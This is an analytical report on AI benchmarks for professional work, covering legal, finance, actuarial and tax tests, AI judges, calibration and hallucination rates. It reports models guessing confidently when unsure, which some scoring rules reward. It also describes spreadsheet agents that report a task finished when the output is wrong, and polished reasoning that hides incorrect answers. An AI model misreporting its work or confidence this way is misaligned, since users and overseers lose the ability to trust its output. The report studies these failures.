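A low score shows that a model is worse than professionals only if professionals would score higher on the same test. Professionals also miss criteria, as the people who built the *FrontierFinance* spreadsheets did. LAB has no scores for lawyers, but a lawyer who met 97% of the criteria, with each miss independent of the others, would pass only 19% of tasks, slightly fewer than Astra for Law.

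In *Agents' Last Exam*, experts contributed projects they had already completed, and graders compare the agents' work with a reference result. The original expert would presumably pass, but a second expert who made different, defensible choices might fail, especially where the answer must fall within 1% of the reference.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

Graders can avoid rubrics by comparing a model's work directly with a person's. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected assignments from professionals in 44 occupations. The assignments took about seven hours each on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work, and each comparison took more than an hour. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, was 13.7%,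 according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, was already close to professionals, while the best models of late 2026 still fail most tasks on LAB. Both results can be true because a blind comparison shows only which piece of work an expert prefers. A partner might prefer a model's memo to an associate's and still refuse to send either to a client. The bankers in *BankerToolBench* similarly distinguished a useful draft from finished work.

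An average preference also counts every loss equally, whether the model's memo was a little dull or would have made the client lose a lawsuit. Claude Opus 4.1 came first partly because of its formatting and slide layout, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The comparisons were not perfectly blind either, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

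The tasks were also simpler than much professional work. Each request gave the full context, and none depended on private software, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request contained less context.

Newer versions of the comparison use AI judges. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set its scale so that professionals' work scored about 1000, and a higher score meant that the judges, on balance, preferred the model's work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current scale instead gives the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a fixed score of 1600, so ratings no longer give a direct comparison with professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November with 1866, but Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. By the usual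 formula for such ratings, the judges would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

| Scoring method | What a high score means | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion pass rate | The work includes most of what experts listed | The missing point may be the one that matters |
| All-pass rate | The work rarely has any gap on the list | Some failures may be trivial |
| Blind comparison | Experts often like the work at least as much as a professional's | Neither piece of work may be fit to use |
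| Match with a reference | The result agrees with the expert's | Other results may be acceptable |

### Errors by AI judges

Human experts agreed with each other on 71% of the GDPval comparisons, and a grading model that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with them on 66%. A judge that matched one expert every time would still often disagree with the others. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model to judge work on the same tasks, and the model matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

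Small judging errors matter much more when a task must pass every criterion. If a report meets all 55 criteria but a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, the report would pass only 58% of the time (0.99^55). Artificial Analysis uses three judges for LAB, but it averages the share of judges who pass the report on every criterion, so the expected score would still be 58%. If the majority decided each criterion instead, and the judges' errors were independent, the report would pass about 98% of the time.

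Judges can also be too lenient, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was with GPT-5.4's spreadsheets. The published scores are therefore not necessarily too low, though they are probably not accurate to the decimal place reported.

A judge may favour models from its own developer. Artificial Analysis checked its three LAB judges, which come from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, and found minimal bias. The separate hallucination check is a bigger concern because it uses an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's models have the lowest hallucination rates. Those models may really hallucinate less, and Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing several checkers. But related models could miss the same errors, in which case GPT-6 Sol would tend to overlook GPT-6.2 Astra's false statements. Repeating the check with another developer's model would help settle this.

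Sun and colleagues avoid AI judges wherever a program can check the result. They argue that judges change with each release and are too lenient to tell nearly correct work from correct work. When they need a judge, for instance to assess a video clip, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program does the scoring.

### Two tests across many professions

Two tests from 2026 each cover many professions. The best model scored 66% on *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026), which ByteDance released in April, and 24% on *Agents' Last Exam* in June. The two figures measure different things. The "success rate" in *Xpertbench* is the weighted share of criteria that the work meets. If a model had an independent 66% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, the average number per task, it would meet all of them in about one in a thousand tasks.

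The 66% is also hard to interpret as a limit on what models can do. ByteDance told its experts to write tasks that models would probably fail, then selected for difficulty again, and the test has no human baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics before experts revised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, though any bias towards its own answers can't have been large, since it came last of the 14 models with 38.2%.

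*Xpertbench* is more useful alongside the finance tests. GPT-5.4 earned 84.7% on *Xpertbench*'s finance tasks, such as a written comparison of two defence companies, but 70.9% on *FrontierFinance* and 58.1% on *BankerToolBench*. All three scores give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the differences. Stricter rubrics or graders might explain some of them, but building a working file from scratch is probably harder for the model than writing an analysis.

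*Agents' Last Exam* reports both kinds of score, which makes it possible to see whether a drop depends on the scoring rule. These are the results for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, the best combination in June:

| Group of tasks | Passed in full | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% |

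Partial credit raises every score but leaves a steep drop. But some of that drop may come from how Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks. They describe Near-Term tasks as ones current agents can partly complete and Last-Exam tasks as ones most agents fail entirely. If they sorted the tasks by how agents had performed, a score near zero on the Last-Exam group was inevitable. The Full-Spectrum group is better evidence about professional work in general because they chose its tasks to cover all 55 fields.

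The exact figures for the hardest group are also unstable. Each task in that group is worth 2.6 percentage points, which is also the best pass rate any system achieved on it. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported a score of 8.6% for Codex on the hardest tasks, but Sun and colleagues have since revised that figure to zero.

The failures seem substantive. When Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters involved misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. If strict file formats were the main problem, most failures would have come at a later stage.

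### What benchmark makers have to gain

Low scores can benefit the companies that publish them. Surge AI, Handshake AI and Snorkel AI provide data or expert labour for AI development, and a test that models fail can help them sell more. Harvey can cite general models' low scores when selling its specialised product. ByteDance has two interests in *Xpertbench*. Its own model, Doubao 2.0 Pro, came third, and the platform that supplied the experts also sells training data and evaluations.

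Companies also replace tests that models have nearly solved. In Snorkel AI's first underwriting test, the best agent was right 90.3% of the time. The top score on its current one, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, is 30.5%, according to the company's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. Harder tests are better for ranking models, but replacing tests this way means there is always a new one with a low top score, however capable models become.

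AI developers have the opposite interest. OpenAI created GDPval, and although a competitor's model ranked first, OpenAI still benefits from the message that models are approaching professional quality. A finding is more convincing when companies with opposite interests both report it. OpenAI's analysis suggested that experts could save time by reviewing a model's work and redoing it where necessary, and Handshake AI's bankers would usually have started from the model's draft, but neither result supports using the work unchecked.

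### Which drops survive a change of scoring rule

The legal drop depends most on the scoring rule, and the banking drop depends on it least.

| Work | Strict result | More lenient result | What happens to the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reports (Astra for Law, December) | 20.8% of tasks passed | 94.4% of criteria met | Shrinks to almost nothing, unless the missed criteria are critical |
| Actuarial cases (GPT-5.5, July) | 56.3%, against 79.6% for people | 64.3% with half credit | Shrinks by about a third, but remains |
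| Banking files (GPT-5.4, April) | All criteria met on at most 2% of tasks | All critical criteria met on 2% of tasks | Remains |
| Tax work (Claude Sonnet 5.5, October) | At most 10.8% of attempts met every criterion | 10.8% met at least 95% of the criteria | Remains |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, easiest to hardest group (GPT-5.5, June) | 38.1% to 0% | 64.7% to 11.2% | Remains, but the grouping may explain part of it |

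Some of these scores are rising quickly. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the best pass rate on nearly the same set of tasks rose from 24.0% in June to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, a September model. The score with partial credit rose from roughly 42% (a weighted average of the three groups) to 63.2%. Both measures improved by at least half, so the progress does not come from strict scoring.

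In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon reached a pass rate of 45.9% on the revised set of 122 tasks, and 77.4% with partial credit. The revised set seems easier than the old one, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher on it and GPT-6 Astra 8 points higher. The best pass rates could also have risen this far even if no model had passed any of the hardest tasks.

The banking and actuarial results come from models several versions old, so those drops may be much smaller today. The more recent tax result is the best evidence in the table that newer models still show a large drop, even when the pass mark allows a few misses.

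## Why does performance fall on specialist work?

Models fail at some specialist tasks because they lack a fact they need, and at others despite having all the necessary facts. The right remedy depends on which kind of failure occurred.

### Rare knowledge

Models learn a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

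Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves made the difference.

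Larger models now look like a more promising remedy than they did at the time. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that matching people on rare facts would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM had. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, later asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether they were real. In their main analysis, of 16 models, accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount published on the topic. On the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size typically raised accuracy by 22 to 24 points, while a tenfold increase in literature raised it by about 8. A tenfold larger model could therefore make up for several hundred times less literature on a topic. This is a rough estimate, since size and topic explained only 60% of the variation and the models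 could list the references they were most confident in.

The problem for leading models is now often retrieving a fact they have already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, then asked about the same fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning first raised these figures to about 83% and 96%.

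The same experiment may help explain why models do so well in exams. Models were worse at answering questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia presented a fact, but this disadvantage disappeared for most models when the question listed possible answers. A multiple-choice exam lets a model recognise a fact it might not recall while writing a report.

Models may also recall only part of what they need. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts that have more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave at least one of the answers 97% to 98% of the time, but the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) gave all of them for only 52% of the questions. In professional work, a partial answer of this kind would be an omission error.

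A lack of rare knowledge cannot explain failures on tasks where the file contains the facts. For example, the models that misjudged insurance claims were given the full policy.

### Rules that were never public

A model trained on public text can learn how insurers usually work, but not a particular insurer's private underwriting rules, however large the model is. Suppose 70% of insurers require a second signature on payments above £10,000, and the rest require one above £5,000. A model that always answers £10,000 would have an average accuracy of 70% across the industry, but an insurer in the smaller group would get the wrong answer every time.

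Language models tend to fill gaps with the usual rule because they learn to produce likely text. This would explain why small models recommended common types of insurance that the fictional insurer in Snorkel AI's test didn't sell. Local law creates a similar problem even when it is public. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes research in which popular knowledge suppressed less popular knowledge, so a model may give the majority rule despite having read the local one.

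This is easier to see when the correct rules are public. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested models on the decision methods of nine famous investors. Benjamin Graham looked for a "margin of safety" by buying shares for less than two-thirds of a company's net asset value. Warren Buffett uses the phrase for a price well below his estimate of what the business is worth. Models sometimes gave one investor's version when asked about the other's. When the numbering of a method's steps skipped a number, as in 1, 2, 3 and 5, models sometimes invented a step to fill the gap. An employee who did not know the method would have no reason to doubt the extra step.

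### Knowing a method and applying it

A model can describe a method correctly and still not follow it. Buffett first asks whether he understands the business. He has said that drug companies are outside his competence, so an analysis of a drug company by his method should stop there. A model that goes on to discuss the share price has not applied the method, even if everything it says about the price is true.

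For each step, Chen and Qu gave a third of the credit for naming it, a third for the right verdict and a third for the supporting details. A missing step earned nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all scored about 0.77 when setting out a method, but between 0.57 and 0.62 when applying one to a new case. Even when setting out a method, they usually lost marks for wrong verdicts and missing details rather than missing steps.

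This evidence is suggestive but preliminary, because only 12 questions tested application and they may have been harder for other reasons. The result also depends heavily on which score is used. An earlier pilot with older models found a 16-point drop in an overall score between explaining single principles and setting out whole methods. That drop did not recur with the newer models, whose overall scores rose slightly. Chen and Qu argue that the overall score rewards fluent writing and hides mistakes in individual steps.

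The models also worked from memory, so some apparent failures to apply principles may have been failures to recall them. In a pilot with ten questions, two inexpensive models scored 0.65 and 0.69 from memory. Their scores rose to 0.81 and 0.84 when they were given three retrieved summaries of relevant principles, but only to 0.73 and 0.72 when they were given the full authoritative source. Chen and Qu attribute the remaining shortfall to poor application. That may be right, but nobody has measured how human experts would score, so a perfect 1 may not be a realistic target.

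Tasks with several steps leave more room for such errors. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested 22 models on CNFinBench, a collection of Chinese financial tasks. The models scored 15.4 points lower on multi-step tasks than on single-step ones. In one type of task, they were better at choosing the right software tool than at filling in its inputs, where they mixed up units and entered wrong numbers. A wrong input early in a sequence can spoil every later step.

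The size of the drop is uncertain. Ding and colleagues limited most answers to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, which could have cut off long plans. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

CNFinBench also provides evidence that exams are not always easier for models than professional work. The median score was 44.5 on professional certification questions and 80 on loan decisions. Models may have scored higher on loan decisions partly because each has only two outcomes, which makes it easier to guess. The exam scoring was also strict, since a model had to choose the right answer every time the researchers shuffled the options.

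### Evidence scattered through a long file

In professional files, the relevant facts are often spread over many pages, and one fact may show where to look for the next. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical limit on how well a model can follow such facts from one to the next in a single response.

They measure information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let b be the number of bits needed to settle the answer, and C the number that one response can carry. A response cannot remove more uncertainty than it has bits, so at least b − C bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns that remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If all the possible answers are about equally plausible, the limit simplifies to:

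maximum accuracy = the smaller of 1 and (C + 1)/b

With C = 200, perfect accuracy is possible until b reaches 201. The limit then falls to 80% at b = 250, 50% at b = 400 and 25% at b = 800. Under the formula, the limit falls steeply from a definite point but without a sudden jump, although Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff".

The formula is hard to apply literally. Needing 400 bits means choosing among 2^400 equally plausible answers, far more than any real question has. And if the documents fully determine the answer, someone who has them faces no uncertainty, so b is zero and the limit never applies. Wan and colleagues assume that b grows with the length of the text and the number of linked facts, then choose the values that best match the models' scores, without measuring b directly. A good match therefore shows that the curve describes the results, but not that limited capacity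 caused them.

The experiment is informative even without the formula. Wan and colleagues hid invented facts among similar but irrelevant ones, then asked questions that required a model to combine up to four of the hidden facts. The table shows scores for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from 2025. A perfect score is 1.

| Length of text (tokens) | One fact, one response | Four linked facts, one response | Four linked facts, separate calls |
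|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The model could find a single fact in a long text and link four facts in a short one, but it could not reliably do both at once. Splitting the question into separate calls helped because each call had to find only one fact. To answer a question about a film directed by the author of *Dune*, for example, the system first asks who wrote *Dune*. It then puts Frank Herbert's name into the question and discards its earlier working. Over all questions with two to four linked facts, this method averaged 0.86, compared with 0.73 for step-by-step reasoning in one response. The method can also introduce errors, because a rewritten question may lose a condition such as a date.

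Current agents already split their work into many calls, so a limit on single responses cannot alone explain their failures on legal or banking files. They still have to decide what to look for, which the experiment made easy by stating the exact question.

### Harder versions of the same task

Performance can fall even when a task needs no rare facts, private rules or long documents. *REASONING GYM* isolates this effect by changing one setting of a puzzle, such as the number of points in a graph. Accuracy dropped on code and algorithm problems, and o3-mini's accuracy also fell by about a third on both graph and geometry problems between the easy and hard settings. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 30% on graphs but only 12% on geometry, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the problem.

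The researchers suggest that models may learn solution templates that fail on harder examples. If so, better training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. When they trained a small model on algorithm problems, its accuracy on algebra, which the training did not cover, rose from 24% to 53%.

Figures for such old models are a poor guide to how much the scores of late-2026 models would drop on the same puzzles. Newer systems still do worse as professional tasks get harder, as Samaya AI's investment research test showed in August 2026. But the harder requests in that test also needed more research, so difficulty alone may not explain the decline.

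### Which remedies address which causes?

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for a missing fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. Real retrieval systems first have to find that paragraph, possibly in far more material.

In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by the data company Databricks, AI agents answered most questions incorrectly even when they had all the source documents. The 133 questions draw on 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. In March 2026, leading models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access, although the bulletins are public. Agents given the whole collection averaged 34.1%. Converting the documents into a more structured form improved scores by 16% in relative terms, which would raise that average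 to about 40%, though Databricks sells the conversion tool and so benefits from this result.

The evidence that training a model on one field helps is mixed. Finance-trained models reached the top three on only one CNFinBench task, but most of them were small, so this is weak evidence of what the same training would do for a leading model. Two of the small models matched much larger ones on financial knowledge, and Finix-S1 came first in a Chinese insurance test, which suggests that specialised training can teach a field's public knowledge. There is less evidence that it improves planning, where the finance-trained models did badly.

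| Cause | Better general models | Retrieval | Training on the field | What the organisation must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare public knowledge | Help considerably | Helps if it finds the right source | Probably helps | Usually nothing |
| Private rules and local practice | Cannot help alone | Helps once the rules are in the collection | Helps only if it includes the organisation's own material | The rules and any unwritten practice |
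| Applying a method | Probably help | Helps if the model has forgotten the method | Little evidence of benefit | Any method of its own |
| Scattered evidence | Help, especially with separate calls | Helps by narrowing the search | Little evidence either way | A complete file |
| Greater difficulty | Help | Does little | Practice on similar problems may help | Usually nothing |

Uploading a folder of private files can still leave a model without the information it needs. The Treasury often revised figures in later bulletins, so an agent could find a number that was correct when published and still give the wrong answer. A company's files may likewise contain three versions of an underwriting rule and omit an exception that staff know about but never wrote down. Someone at the company has to mark the current version and write down the exception, because no model can work out either from public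 text.

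## Why do wrong expert answers look right?

When a model applies the usual rule instead of an insurer's private one, its memo has the same headings, vocabulary and firm recommendation as a correct memo, so the writing gives no sign of the mistake. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand a clause is more likely to write about it vaguely or leave a question in the margin.

### Why polish is weak evidence of substance

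People usually learn the form and the substance of professional work together. Someone who can write a convincing report on an insurer's reserves has probably spent years calculating reserves, so a polished report is a fair sign of competence. A language model learns form and substance from very different amounts of text. Almost every legal memo in its training data shows how lawyers organise and word a memo, but very few mention the rule in any particular small jurisdiction.

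Suppose 80% of memos are right, whether associates or a model wrote them, and that associates write polished prose in 90% of their right memos and 30% of their wrong ones. A polished memo from an associate is then right 92% of the time (0.72/0.78). If the model's prose is polished in 99% of its memos, right or wrong, a polished memo from the model is right 80% of the time. A partner who trusted the model's polish as much as an associate's would expect about 8 wrong memos in every 100 polished ones from the model and get 20.

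Finished files can also look good but be inaccurate. In the banking test, Claude Opus 4.6 came first for presentation even though its spreadsheets were full of typed-in numbers instead of formulas.

A model's visible reasoning can look thorough and still reach a wrong answer. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested five small or older models on logic puzzles that ask whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition. For example, the conditions "A or B", "not A" and "not B" have no solution. At difficulty levels where Llama3-70B had mixed results, it was right on 53% of solvable puzzles but only 16% of unsolvable ones. It wrongly claimed a solution existed in 80% of its responses to the unsolvable puzzles. Asking it to track each condition and check its assumptions made these false claims more frequent.

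On the solvable puzzles, wrong answers from Llama3-8B mentioned about as many of the conditions as correct answers from Qwen3-14B and devoted a larger share of their text to checking. A reader looking for signs of care would have found them in both. On unsolvable puzzles, a specific method, splitting the problem into cases and looking for contradictions, raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 13% to 85%. Late-2026 models are far stronger, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they fail, but the experiment shows that an answer can look carefully checked without following the right procedure.

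### Calibration and what an average can hide

A reader who can't judge an answer by its prose might ask the model how sure it is. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

Most models use more than one level of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and measure the gap in each. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

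expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are correct, a gap of 5 points. Its expected calibration error over all 200 answers is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15 points.

A low error can hide a dangerous speciality, because the formula groups answers by confidence and not by subject. In this invented example, a law firm's model gives every answer at 90% confidence:

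| Questions | Number | Correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commercial law | 900 | 837 (93%) | 3 points too cautious |
| Local insolvency law | 100 | 63 (63%) | 27 points overconfident |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | None |

The expected calibration error is zero, yet more than a third of the insolvency team's answers would be wrong. The firm would find the problem only by measuring calibration separately for each speciality.

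Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful either. The model in the table assigns 90% confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so a lawyer could not use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The missed emergencies in the psychiatric triage study raised the same problem.

### Overconfidence on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. For Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model gives an answer and a confidence level. The leaderboard calculates calibration error by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaging the squares, and taking the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. If answers fell into two equal groups, one with no gap and one with a 40-point gap, expected calibration error, which averages the gaps without squaring them, would be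 20, while the leaderboard's measure would be about 28.

The first models on the exam had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Errors have since fallen a lot, partly just because accuracy rose. A model that is always 100% sure has an error of about 90 points if it gets 10% of answers right, but about 45 if it gets 55% right. The last column shows roughly what each model's error would be if it were always certain. The first two rows are the leading models on 24 November 2026, and the others are models that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed in May.

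| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost as overconfident as a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer. The second-place model was about equally accurate, but its error of 20 means its average confidence was at most about 67%. Hard questions therefore don't inevitably lead to overconfidence.

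The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met that standard. Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The effect should be weaker for models released since, but they may still make some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also cause some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong, although the organisers have spent the past year cleaning up the questions.

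### AA-Omniscience and answering when unsure

Another approach is to see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining earns nothing. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

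The test also has a "hallucination rate", which uses the word more broadly than usual. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a harder set of 3,000. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly what happens on 100 questions:

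| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partial or declined | 37 | 10 |
| Share right, counting only right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to be right. If a wrong answer does no harm, Claude Fable 5.1 is more useful. Gemini 4 Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right one does good, and in medicine or law a wrong answer often does far more harm than that.

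A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model can get one by declining most questions. That is probably how MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, got the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September. Overall scores can also hide differences between professions. In the first results, the top models in the six domains came from three developers, so a law firm would need to look at the law scores. Even those scores measure only recall of facts, and a model that declines to answer when it cannot recall a statute could still choose the wrong valuation method without flagging the error.

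### Why training may reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess.

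Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40. Guessing on those 40 would add, on average, 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The last row of the table uses the weights in Artificial Analysis' current overall index, which gives up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate.

| Scoring rule | Guesses on the other 40 | Declines the other 40 |
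|---|---|---|
| One point if right, nothing otherwise | 68 | 60 |
| One point if right, minus one if wrong | 36 | 60 |
| Weights in the overall index (maximum 15) | 6.8 | 11 |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses w points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. A penalty of one point is therefore too lenient for advice that ought to be right nine times in ten.

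The argument explains why models answer when unsure, but it explains their confident tone less well. Ordinary grading neither penalizes nor rewards a model for adding that it is guessing, so a developer who trains only for the score has no reason to preserve the warning. A penalty helps only if the model can tell its weak answers from its strong ones.

Hallucination rates have moved in different directions at different developers since 2025. That November, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's latest models have rates of 4% and 11%. They were scored on the revised test, which has fewer easy questions, but that change should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol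 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 they led the test because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's positions depended more on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports. Claude Fable 5.1's rate then reached 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5, in the September results of Artificial Analysis (2026). Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than its predecessor, so its net score did not change, although a leaderboard that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

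Developers' own figures can be hard to compare with these. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The company said that, after its fixes, the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Even 4.2% is far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model. Easier questions, a different definition or both could explain the gap, so a buyer needs to know what a hallucination rate counts before relying on it.

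### Failures that look like finished work

An agent's failure is obvious when it stops halfway through a spreadsheet, but when it returns a complete file with a wrong total, the user has to find the error. *SheetMind*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, compared these kinds of failure by running the same spreadsheet agent on 221 tasks with three OpenAI models.

| Model | Tasks failed | Share of failures that never finished | Share of failures with wrong values |
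|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 128 | 59% (about 76 tasks) | 24% (about 31 tasks) |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 42% (39 tasks) | 28% (26 tasks) |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 30% (about 26 tasks) | 34% (about 29 tasks) |

The share of tasks with wrong values stayed at 13% or 14%, but these tasks made up a larger proportion of failures because the better models got stuck less often. A user who noticed only unfinished runs would have seen failures drop from 34% of tasks to 12% and might have concluded that the agent had become almost three times as reliable.

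The software around a model also affects how visible its failures are. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with and without a planner that splits the request into smaller jobs and a checker that reviews each step. They counted a failure as silent if the agent reported that it had finished but the content was wrong.

| Set-up | Passed | Failed visibly | Failed silently | Share of apparently finished files that were right |
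|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55.2% | 11.8% | 33.0% | 63% |
| With checker | 59.7% | 5.0% | 35.3% | 63% |
| With planner | 56.6% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 69% |
| With both | 58.4% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 71% |

The checker alone gave the highest pass rate, but a file that looked finished was no more likely to be right. The planner barely changed the pass rate but turned many silent failures into visible ones. A company that chose by pass rate would use the checker alone and get one and a half times as many silently wrong files as it would with both additions.

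A user might notice some of the silent failures on opening the file, such as the 17 wrong or missing charts among GPT-5-mini's failures with both additions. The exact rates would also be different for current agents building a financial model, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and the tasks are short edits.

### From invented content to omissions

A citation check can catch an invented case but not an omission, which takes much longer to find. Suppose a model writes a legal memo that has 20 citations and summarises a folder of 30 documents. If each citation takes three minutes to check, a lawyer can check them all in an hour. If each document takes 20 minutes to read, the lawyer may have to spend ten hours reading the folder to find out whether the memo left out an important clause, and the model was supposed to save that time.

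Omissions and other missed requirements now cause more failures than hallucinations do in some of the best systems. Astra for Law failed about 95 of its 120 legal tasks in December, and its handful of material hallucinations can explain very few of those failures.

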